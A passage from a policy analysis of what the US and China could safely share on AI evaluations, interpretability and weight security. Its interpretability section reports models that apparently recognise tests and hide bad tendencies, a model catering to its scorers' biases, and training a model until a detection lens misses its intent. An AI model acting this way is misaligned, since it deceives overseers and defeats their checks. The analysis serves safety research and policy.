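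Beijing also cannot directly check that nobody ordered the intrusion. The traces make the claim more believable, since they help defenders stop the agent and a deliberate attacker would normally want to hide them. They do not prove it, because an attacker could sacrifice one operation to protect another. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Washington should therefore assume that Beijing may use anything in the notice for other purposes.

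### Bending standards to national advantage

The main political objection to protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, is that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests, sometimes at others' expense. Their example is a World Trade Organization agreement that requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, so that countries cannot favour their own companies. But Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese actors have used the agreement to justify imposing certain International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standards on foreign companies in China, when Chinese actors had largely pushed those standards through and benefited from them.

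Bucknall and colleagues also cite research that found that such misuse by Chinese actors is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work effectively. This is reassuring about large organisations with established procedures, but less useful for predicting a negotiation between two rivals. Each could veto a standard it saw as harmful, but the two might then agree on one too vague to improve safety. Bucknall and colleagues warn that politics can also make standards less scientifically rigorous.

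Suspicion could prevent agreement even on a fair standard. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. A common format for recording the time of an incident and the systems affected is unlikely to raise this suspicion, because it does not limit either country's models. A safety threshold might raise it. For example, a threshold that counted every open-weight model as unsafe because users can remove its safeguards could hit Chinese developers harder than their American competitors. The two governments could therefore agree on definitions and reporting formats first, and leave limits on models for later.

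### Shared software and shared computers

Shared software and shared computing power carry very different risks, although Bucknall and colleagues rated them together. Test software gives tasks to a model, records its answers and scores them. The tasks can be kept in separate files, so a state can share the program without sharing dangerous questions. Britain's AI Security Institute developed one such package, Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation developed another, Moonshot. An international network of AI safety institutes used both in a trial of joint testing.

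Bucknall and colleagues consider packages such as Inspect and Moonshot unlikely to expose sensitive details of national infrastructure. A rival could still hide a backdoor in a package. Users can reduce that risk by reading the package's source code and running it on a computer with no outside connection.

A shared computing cluster is much easier to misuse. Suppose the two countries shared 1,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each fragment of text. Retraining a model with 70 billion weights on a billion fragments would therefore take:

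6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The cluster could finish this in about 18 minutes. A team with permission to use it for a month of safety experiments could easily hide a job that short. The team might retrain an open-weight model to help with cyberattacks, then take the new weights home.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that sharing a system makes it easier for each side to detect a rival's progress towards a decisive capability. This works only if each side can see what the other is running, but either might refuse to reveal its safety experiments. The partners could restrict the shared cluster to published models and jobs that both had approved, and bar anyone from removing trained weights. These rules would make misuse harder, but they would also exclude research on unreleased models, where early warnings of danger might be most valuable.

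Rivals have sometimes accepted the risks of shared facilities because a project was too expensive to build alone. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Cost is a weaker reason for the United States and China to share computing facilities, because their leading developers already have many chips. The two countries could instead run the same test software on their own computers and exchange the results they were willing to disclose. A shared computing cluster would be more useful to countries that cannot afford their own, and a United Nations advisory body has called for wider access to AI infrastructure.

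## Sharing evaluation methods while withholding dangerous findings

A government can share test software without sharing the test questions, and it can share other parts of an evaluation separately too. Suppose an American government institute gives an unreleased model 40 secret hacking tasks, and the model solves 12. The work behind that result has seven parts, and a Chinese team would learn something different from each.

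| Layer | In this example | What the rival would learn | Could the institute share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical method | How to calculate the uncertainty in the score | Nothing about the model | Yes, openly |
| Software | The program that sets the tasks and records the answers | How to run tests more efficiently | Usually |
| Task design | Which skills to test and how hard to make the tasks | Which abilities worry the Americans | In general terms |
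| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the model's best work | How to get more out of its own models | Only what is already public |
| Test items | The 40 tasks and their solutions | Practice material, and perhaps ways to attack | No, apart from harmless samples |
| Score | 12 out of 40 | How capable the model is | Only if the government decides to |
| Hazardous detail | Working attack code and records of how the model wrote it | How to do the same | No, except to warn a victim |

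People who disagree about sharing evaluation research often have different layers of it in mind. Bucknall and colleagues worry mainly about elicitation and about sensitive subjects such as cyberattacks, and see little danger in sharing the software.

### What 12 out of 40 reveals

The model solved 30% of the tasks, but another 40 of the same kind might have given a different result. To state this uncertainty, a statistician treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool and asks which true success rates, p, would make a score of 30% unsurprising. At 95% confidence, these are the rates for which:

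|0.30 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 40)

The square root is the typical distance between a sample's score and the true rate, and about 95% of samples' scores fall within 1.96 times that distance. Solving for p gives the Wilson interval, which here runs from about 18% to 45%. The calculation uses no information about the tasks, so the institute could publish it in full or teach it with invented scores.

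It could also cover common mistakes, such as treating related tasks as independent. Suppose the 40 tasks are ten software flaws in four versions each, and the model solves either every version of a flaw or none. The evidence is then closer to three successes out of ten, and the range widens to between 11% and 60%. Learning this correction would make a Chinese evaluator less likely to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one, without revealing anything about the American model.

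The score is more sensitive. On its own, "12 out of 40" means little, because the tasks could be trivial or extremely hard. But if the institute adds that a certain public model solved four of the tasks, Chinese engineers can run that model themselves and estimate how far ahead the secret model is. With a second score six months later, they would also learn how fast the Americans are improving.

Guest and Williams worry about such disclosures when a government has not approved them. They also point to historical cases in which states made relations more stable by deliberately revealing military capabilities. A government might therefore publish a score to reassure a rival that a new model is less dangerous than rumoured. Officials should make that decision, and an engineer at an expert dialogue should not make it for them by accident.

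### Why elicitation is the hard layer

A model's score depends on how hard evaluators try to bring out its abilities. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". The instruction greatly improved performance on many tasks, so evaluators found it valuable, and some developers now build it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. It helped with dangerous tasks as well as ordinary ones.

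More elaborate elicitation has the same property. Evaluators may connect the model to hacking tools, write software that lets it keep notes and check its own work, or train it further on similar problems. Suppose this raises the score from 12 tasks to 22. A company could sell the improved system as a better programming agent, and a rival that learned these techniques could improve its own agents. Elicitation therefore has much higher capability spillover than any other part of the evaluation method.

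Some evaluation settings are harmless to share. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, ten attempts will produce at least one success about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. An evaluator who allows ten attempts will therefore report a much higher score than one who allows a single attempt on the same model. The two countries could make their scores easier to compare by agreeing on the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools allowed, without revealing the prompts or software that make a model work better.

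Withholding the rest creates a safety risk. Suppose Chinese evaluators use weak elicitation on a Chinese model, see it solve 12 tasks and approve the release of its weights. If criminals later find the method that lets it solve 22, nobody can recall the copies. The institute could reduce this risk by revealing the typical increase in score from stronger elicitation, but not the method, so that the other side can leave a margin for error. It could also share methods that are already public.

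### When a test becomes a guide

Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on evaluations is unlikely to directly advance the frontier of AI, because testing a system does not improve it. But they warn that a way of measuring a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to build it.

A developer who wants a model that can hack into power stations needs to know whether each change in training helped, and a good test makes it possible to find out within hours. If software can check the answers, the developer can also train the model on the test's tasks, rewarding it for each success, as companies do with mathematics. The better a test separates skilled models from unskilled ones, the more it helps such a developer. Tests of safe behaviour can be used in the same way, but this is welcome because a rival that trains its models to do well on them may end up with safer models.

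The danger differs between fields. Hacking tests are the most useful for training, because a program can check immediately whether an attack worked and the test network may closely resemble a real one. States also use cyberattacks against each other in peacetime, so a gain in hacking ability affects their relative power. But some findings become safer to share over time. If a model discovers a flaw in widely used software, the evaluators can keep the flaw secret until the software's owner fixes it, then share it as an example.

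No repair makes biological and chemical findings safe, because people remain vulnerable to pathogens and poisons. Tests in these fields are less useful for training models, since a computer usually cannot check whether a proposed procedure would work in a laboratory. But a correct written answer may itself be hazardous. Criminals and terrorists are the most likely to benefit from it, because both governments already employ biological and chemical experts. A private warning that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon would therefore do less harm than publishing the finding, particularly if the warning left out which steps the model helped with.

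Findings about the recipient's own model may be the easiest to share. If American evaluators discovered that a Chinese model would help someone make a nerve agent, telling its developer before the model's release would protect both countries. The warning would reveal something about how the Americans test, but nothing about how capable American models are.

Tests of safeguards also carry less risk. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a model and evaluating the monitor that watches it, and they do not expect cooperation on monitors to strengthen a rival's strategic capabilities in the way that cooperation on model evaluations could. The two sides could exchange invented records of AI agents at work, including some that show misconduct, and count how many cases of misconduct each monitor catches. They could also share tests of false or biased answers, especially across languages,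 where each side needs speakers of the other's language, though they would have to leave out political content.

### Separating the method from the finding

Researchers have tried several ways to publish useful work on dangerous capabilities without revealing dangerous information. An early attempt was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024. Experts wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous steps, such as the background needed to understand them, and then removed questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Anyone could use the rest to test a model or to check whether a method for deleting dangerous knowledge had worked.

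The substitution makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that knows the background may still be unable to help with the steps that matter. Ren and colleagues found a strong link between scores on the biology questions and general capability, which suggests that a rising score may reflect little more than broad knowledge. Published questions can also end up in training data. The benchmark is now more useful for teaching a method than for judging a new model.

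Keeping the questions private avoids that problem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about procedures that could be used for good or harm. The data company Scale AI developed it with the American government's AI testing centre and announced it in October 2026. Scale kept the questions private but published overall results for about 30 frontier models. On average, the models answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that score is only about 63% to 71%, if the questions are independent.

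Even these averages contain a finding that a criminal might find useful. When a model recognised that a question could have harmful uses, it still answered in most cases. Scale revealed this without showing which questions to ask, and developers need to know it to fix the fault. Publishing an average is therefore a compromise, and the right level of detail depends on whether defenders or attackers can act on it sooner.

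In a related arrangement, a third party holds both the questions and the models. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, started such a programme in July 2026. Experts submit questions in their fields and learn how leading models perform on them. Developers submit models and learn how they compare with others, but do not get the questions. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and use models that handle both images and text.

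This works because everyone involved trusts the agency. But a Chinese company would be very unlikely to send unreleased weights to the American government, and the American government would not send its hacking tasks to Beijing. Bucknall and colleagues note that early prototypes of secure testing environments can keep test data private. Combined with confidential computing, such an environment could let one side supply the model and the other supply the tasks.

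But a sealed machine is poorly suited to elicitation. Evaluators normally read the model's failed attempts, notice that it misunderstood a tool or stopped too early, and try again with a better prompt. To do this they need to see the model's answers, which would reveal a good deal about it. The arrangement therefore suits a fixed set of tasks but is likely to miss some of what a determined user could get the model to do.

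### Reporting only whether a model passed a threshold

A developer can also withhold the score and report only whether it exceeded an agreed limit. If the limit were a 25% success rate and the institute announced that the model had exceeded it, a rival would learn that the model solved at least 11 of the 40 tasks, but not whether it solved 12 or 35.

With so few tasks, the announcement may claim more than the evidence supports. The range for 12 out of 40 runs from 18% to 45%, so the true rate could be above or below the 25% limit. By the same calculation, the institute could be confident that the model is below the limit only if the model solved four tasks or fewer, and confident that it is above only if it solved 16 or more. The institute would need to report any score from five to 15 as "unclear". A larger test would make unclear results less common. The two governments could also agree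 to treat every unclear result as above the limit, which would cause more false alarms but fewer missed dangers.

Reporting against several limits reveals more than reporting against one. If a developer reports whether its model passed 25%, 50% and 75%, a rival can tell which quarter of the scale the score is in. Frequent reports would also reveal roughly when the model passed each limit.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has adopted a different kind of threshold. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December. Under this policy, the company compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

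| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the frontier models that companies keep under their own control | Further analysis of the risks, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
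| L3 | At least as strong as the frontier models | The committee's approval, and evidence of a sufficient margin before the risk becomes unacceptable |

DeepSeek records the margin internally for the top tier. If it published only a model's tier, foreign governments would get a useful warning without learning the tasks, the score or the margin.

Unlike a fixed limit, relative tiers shift when someone releases a stronger open-weight model. A system that would have been in L2 then falls to L1, although it is just as dangerous as before. To place its own model correctly, DeepSeek also has to run the same tests on foreign models or rely on published scores, which may come from evaluators who allowed more attempts or used better tools. Shared methods would make DeepSeek's tiers more reliable even if no American company revealed anything new about its models.

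### Joint tests by the safety institutes

Joint testing among friendly governments has covered both sensitive and harmless subjects. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024. In one test, the American institute gave the model 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best other model tested, and the institutes published both figures. The difference is only four challenges, so the uncertainty is considerable. OpenAI gave the institutes access to the model before its release, which it would be much less likely to do for a Chinese institute.

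In November 2024 a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began with safer material. Its pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, using the test packages Inspect and Moonshot. American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 the members tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin, and then tested agents for leaks of private information, fraud and hacking.

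In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by the United Kingdom, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul in July 2026, discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents and completed the network's first guidance on best practice.

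China is not a member of the network, and Chinese organisations formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. But the network has put its guidance online, so Chinese evaluators can already use it. The members have in effect decided that the methods in it are safe for a rival to read, which makes the guidance a convenient starting point for talks with China. A joint test would be a bigger step. Bucknall and colleagues warn that it may require privileged access to the test systems or the model, and either partner could tamper with them.

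The pilot suggests that countries could avoid this problem by each downloading the same open-weight model, running the same harmless tasks on their own computers and comparing results. Neither would have to give the other's engineers access to its systems, and the scores would reveal no secrets because the model is public.

### Can a method earn trust without its results?

Evaluators judge a method largely by what it finds. If the Americans recommend a way of testing for hacking ability but keep every result secret, Chinese evaluators cannot tell whether it detects dangerous models or misses them. They might suspect that the Americans chose a weak method to give them false confidence. Sharing methods without results could then lead both countries to produce reassuring reports without becoming much safer.

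The comparison on a public model partly addresses this objection. Suppose an open-weight model solves 30% of some programming tasks in the American team's version of a test and 48% in the Chinese team's version. The teams can exchange records and look for the cause. Perhaps one team allowed more attempts, or one team's software rejected correct answers. If the cause is the Chinese team's better elicitation, that team would have to decide how much to explain, but the Americans would at least know that their test underestimates the model.

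The two sides could also test the shared method by hiding harmless skills in models for each other to find. One team would train a small model to hide a skill, such as translating an invented language, unless the prompt contains a password. The other team would then use the method to look for hidden skills. A method that repeatedly fails this test deserves little trust.

An evaluation method that passes testing might still fail when applied to a frontier model's knowledge of biology. Evaluators struggle to extrapolate like this even when they can see every result. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several agents.

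Their doubts weaken both the objection and the reply. If a score is weak evidence of anything beyond its own test, seeing the rival's secret scores would give less assurance than the objection assumes. Open trials are probably enough to establish trust in the statistics and the software. They give much less reason to trust the elicitation, and they cannot show that the other side uses the method honestly on its secret models. Showing that would require the kind of proof verification researchers are trying to develop.

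### The proposed exchange of testing practices

Bessent has twice raised the idea of exchanging practices with China. In May, he announced a protocol on non-state actors that was to consist of best practices, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). On 10 November, he was more specific and mentioned evaluating and testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a brief report on the September agreement, did not mention testing.

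There has been little visible follow-up. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. In the remarks KJZZ reported, Trump did not say whether his "joint guardrails" with Xi would include testing. By early December, neither government had published a list of practices to exchange or named the agencies that would handle the exchange.

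Each side may also see the exchange as a chance to learn about the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Because Chinese officials can read this too, they may send people who say as little as possible. They would have less to fear if the two sides fixed the agenda in advance, layer by layer.

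Testing open-weight models is a suitable topic for exchange. Under its new policy, DeepSeek removes its online service's protections when it tests any model it plans to release openly, because those protections are not included with the weights. American developers of open-weight models face the same problem. Engineers from the two countries could compare how they run such tests, how many attempts they allow and how they report uncertainty, without sharing dangerous questions or the scores of unreleased models.

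## Interpretability research and its two uses

Evaluators see only how a model behaves during a test, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside the model, where they might find faults that don't show in its behaviour. The same knowledge can help engineers build better models. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability research, so officials cannot get a risk estimate for it from their paper.

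### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that dozens of layers update in turn. The list at the last layer determines the next token. The earlier lists are hard to interpret because a single number usually contributes to many unrelated ideas.

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes one solution. Researchers use a second, smaller network to find combinations of numbers, called "features", that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Researchers then trace how features activate one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates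 "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

Researchers at Anthropic published a newer method in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It turns the numbers at a middle layer into a list of words the model is inclined to use, now or later:

1. Take the list of numbers, h, at one layer and one token.
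2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in h would change the numbers at the last layer, for this token and every later one. The result is a table of effects called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Repeat this across 1,000 varied prompts and average the results into one matrix, J, for that layer. The average keeps the general tendency to use a word and removes what is peculiar to one prompt.
4. Multiply h by J, which estimates what the remaining layers would usually make of it.
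5. Apply the model's own final step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and read the words at the top.

A toy model with two numbers per token shows why the matrix matters. At the last layer, the first number is the score for "bug" and the second is the score for "done". A middle layer holds (1, 3), and the later layers usually turn (a, b) into (2b, a). The logit lens, an older method, reads the middle layer as if it were the last, so "done" scores higher, by 3 to 1. The Jacobian lens first converts (1, 3) into (6, 1), so "bug" scores higher.

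In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. The model counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. The researchers can also test whether the model uses a word's representation by removing it, or swapping it for another, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

### What the lens can and cannot detect

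In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" inside the model even when its answer did not express them. "Fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when the model seemed to recognise a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed those representations, the model could show malicious tendencies it had not shown before. They also applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in one that was disposed to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that catered to the biases of the models scoring its answers.

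Finding a fault is easier when someone already knows it is there. Amodei describes a harder exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. The exercise shows that these tools can help an investigation, but it doesn't show that they would find a fault nobody planted.

The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues also found that when they suppressed the activity the lens reads, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences. A harmful habit that works automatically might therefore never appear in the list. Inspectors who see "trick" have a reason to investigate, but they cannot conclude that a model is safe when nothing suspicious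 appears.

Other research gives similar reasons for caution. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a component may not have the role researchers assign to it, even if it is necessary for a behaviour, contains readable information about that behaviour, and restores the behaviour when it is itself restored. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds it unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss, and lists false confidence among the field's risks.

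In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, though he was more confident that the field would reach it within five to ten years. Evidence from 2026 suggests that interpretability can supply useful leads but cannot yet certify a model as safe.

### The safety case for sharing

A model with a hidden goal is dangerous whichever country built it. American and Chinese developers train similar networks, so a method that works on one country's models has a reasonable chance of working on the other's. Each side could also use the Jacobian lens privately, since the method requires only the model and ordinary prompts.

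Shared methods could also give the two governments common evidence. If American researchers report that models sometimes recognise tests and hide bad tendencies, Chinese engineers can look for the same pattern in a Chinese model. As with evaluations, the two sides could compare their results on the same open-weight model.

This works less well for secret models, because an inspector needs the weights to calculate the matrix. Without a neutral data centre, a rival would have to trust a state's report on its own model.

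Wide use of a detection method can also make it less reliable. If a developer trains a model until "secretly" no longer appears in the lens, the model may lose its bad intention or may represent it in a form the lens misses. A government could therefore share the method but keep some of its own audits in reserve. The risk also exists at home, where a careless developer could train a model this way.

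### How interpretability can improve models

Debugging is the most obvious route to spillover. Suppose a model fails to report an error in some code. If the lens shows that the model registered the error but did not mention it, the developer should work on the model's answers rather than its knowledge of programming. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses how interpretability could improve elicitation, which is also the part of evaluation research with the most capability spillover.

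Researchers can also use interpretability to steer a model. Anthropic once strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Gurnee and colleagues used their interpretability findings to design a training method. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations too, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. When they removed the new internal representations, most of the improvement disappeared. They describe the method as general-purpose, so a developer might replace the ethical principles with good programming habits or obedience to a commander.

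Training could become cheaper if researchers understood what a model learns and when. Barez and colleagues survey methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data and for forecasting behaviour during training. A developer who could do this well might leave out useless data or stop a failing run early.

Interpretability can also remove an obstacle to deployment. Amodei gives the example of mortgage decisions, where the law can require an explanation that today's models cannot provide. He writes that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that value explanations.

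Knowledge of a model's internals can also help someone weaken its safeguards.

### How strong is the Hyena example?

People who worry about spillover from interpretability research often cite Hyena, an alternative to the Transformer. In a Transformer, the standard design for language models, a mechanism called attention compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the computation attention requires, and engineers have long looked for a mechanism that needs less.

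Anthropic researchers had found components in Transformers called induction heads. These look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Dr Chen" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Chen" when "Dr" appears again. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) tested designs that need less computation than Transformers on this ability and on a related task called associative recall. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then has to give the number that goes with "a".

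| Two-layer model | Induction test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 100% |
| S4D, an earlier alternative | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier alternative | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% |

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made these tests harder with longer texts and larger vocabularies, and used them to identify what a replacement for attention would need. They write that the tests were "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They replaced attention with long convolutions, which use learned filters to combine information from across a text, and with multiplications that depend on the input.

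The paper credits interpretability research directly, which is good evidence that it influenced the tests. The evidence that the tests influenced the design is also fairly good. *Hyena Hierarchy* used them to compare several kinds of filter, and designs that did better on the tests also tended to predict ordinary text better. But Hyena also drew on signal processing and earlier state-space models, which carry information forward in a compressed memory, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* cites an earlier source for the associative recall test. Engineers might therefore have built something similar without the work on induction heads.

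The evidence for a large gain in capability is much weaker. At 355 million weights, training Hyena took about 18% fewer operations than training a Transformer (3.93 × 10¹⁹ compared with 4.77 × 10¹⁹). Hyena was slightly worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 9.2 compared with 9.1 for the Transformer (lower is better). In the smaller pair of models, the saving in operations was under 1%. Hyena's operator was about 100 times faster than attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on short ones.

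Its successors have done better in a specialised field. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, trained models of up to 40 billion weights 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than comparable Transformers. The best-known of these models, Evo 2, works with DNA. The models still included some attention layers, and much of the speed came from designing the calculations to suit the chips. The team acknowledged that researchers had found it hard to replace Transformers with other hybrids as the standard for language.

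It is harder than it once was to argue that no design inspired by interpretability has lasted at scale. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes frontier models that combine standard attention with linear attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Two of the model families that *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three linear layers for every layer of full attention, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear similarly replaces most of its full attention.

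These models do not use Hyena's convolutions, but researchers still test such designs with associative recall. *MDN* (2026) calls a harder version of the test "highly predictive" of how well a model handles language, and describes Kimi's attention as optimised for recall. So interpretability has contributed to a line of tests that engineers in both countries now use. Nobody has shown how much later those engineers would have reached the same designs without it. A before-and-after comparison can measure the spillover of a training method, but not of an idea that influenced many people over several years.

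### What researchers publish and what remains private

Interpretability is an unusually open field. Anthropic published the mathematics and known weaknesses of the Jacobian lens, along with interactive examples. Readings from open-source models are also online for anyone to compare with their own. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses Anthropic invited from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Barez and colleagues released code that reproduces key findings from the methods they survey.

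Chinese groups also publish interpretability research. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope, a set of networks that find features in one of Meta's open-weight models. The open weights of China's Qwen and Kimi models also let American researchers study their internals. For most leading American models, only researchers at the companies that own them can do this.

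This openness has limits. Christopher Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and started its interpretability work, wrote that the company does not consider any research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and has a formal review process for difficult cases. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible* takes a simpler precaution. It reports combined results from simple prompts and a small model, and releases no harmful prompts.

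A government deciding what to share could distinguish between three kinds of output:

| Output | Example | What a rival would gain | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | The steps for calculating the Jacobian lens | Better checks on its own models, and some help with debugging | Publish, after reviewing any insight into how to build better models |
| Software tool | Code that finds features in an open-weight model | The same, with less engineering work | Publish if it works on public models and reveals nothing about private systems |
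| Finding about one unreleased model | Evidence that the model recognises tests, or a map of the activity behind its refusals | Clues to the model's abilities and weak points | Withhold, but warn others if their models may have the same fault |

Sharing a general method can be riskier than sharing software. Code for displaying features may save a rival a week, while a single page explaining why a new architecture learns faster could save months. The finding in the last row becomes less sensitive once the model is on sale, because a rival can then test its abilities directly. At that point, the developer may learn more from outside criticism than it loses by publishing. Gurnee and colleagues wrote mainly about Claude models and kept the weights secret.

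Withholding the basic methods would achieve little because so much is already public. A state can still withhold unpublished insights into architecture, software adapted to its own largest models, and detailed findings about models still in development.

### Chip controls and open publication

Amodei links interpretability to export controls, but he wants to restrict chips, not research. He argues that limiting China's access to chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of this lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without the controls, he expects that the United States and China would reach powerful AI at the same time and that neither could then slow down.

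In the same essay, Amodei called for researchers across the scientific community to work on interpretability. He thought academics were well placed to help because much of the research needs little computing power. He also wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another. Researchers at a Chinese university can read what these academics and companies publish and do similar work with few advanced chips, which helps if the aim is to make every developer's models safer.

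But an insight into architecture could weaken chip controls. At the model size where Hyena saved 18% of the operations, a developer with a fixed supply of chips could do as much training as if it had 21% more chips. The saving may not hold for larger models, but a state that relies on chip controls to preserve its lead should be more careful about sharing research that reduces the need for chips.

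Amodei's own estimate of the American lead in November 2026 was also well below the buffer he had hoped for. Chinese developers may therefore reach dangerous capabilities before American researchers finish the work that the buffer was meant to protect. This strengthens the case for giving Chinese developers detection methods early, even for someone who supports strict chip controls.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that models nobody can explain are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It therefore recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. If that reasoning is right, better interpretability would also make the Chinese army more willing to use AI.

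Supporters of open publication reply that the field is still too weak to justify secrecy. They say that openness lets more researchers find mistakes and helps newcomers build on earlier results, and that a method deserves more trust after outsiders have tried to break it. They also argue that interpretability has so far done little to improve the strongest models. Their critics answer that it has done little for alignment either, and that a method good enough to expose hidden goals could probably improve capabilities too. A few discoveries may account for most of the harm and benefit, so a long record of harmless papers is weak evidence about the next one, and nobody can withdraw an idea once it is online.

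The argument for openness is strongest for methods of detection, which help a developer find a fault but don't show how to fix it. It is weaker for discoveries about why networks learn efficiently. Researchers could first share such a discovery with a few trusted colleagues, and publish it only if they think it would help safety more than capability. Rival states would find this hard to do together, because each would have to decide which of the other's researchers to trust.

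## Why weight security and cyber defence are held back

Research on protecting model weights from theft does little to make models more capable. Governments and companies still keep most of the details secret, because the rival's spies are among the most likely thieves and could use a description of the defences to get past them.

American agencies treat Chinese hackers as a current threat. In August 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were seeking long-term access to critical infrastructure networks worldwide. A year later, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, 2026) described tools that help hackers hide their location while attacking such networks. Chinese officials also have grounds for suspicion. *Securing AI Model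 Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

A description of the barriers protecting a model could help an attacker considerably. In a hypothetical case with four independent barriers, suppose an attacker who knows nothing about them has a 20% chance of getting past each one. The chance of getting past all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a description raises the chance at each barrier to 50%, the overall chance becomes 6.25%, about 39 times as high.

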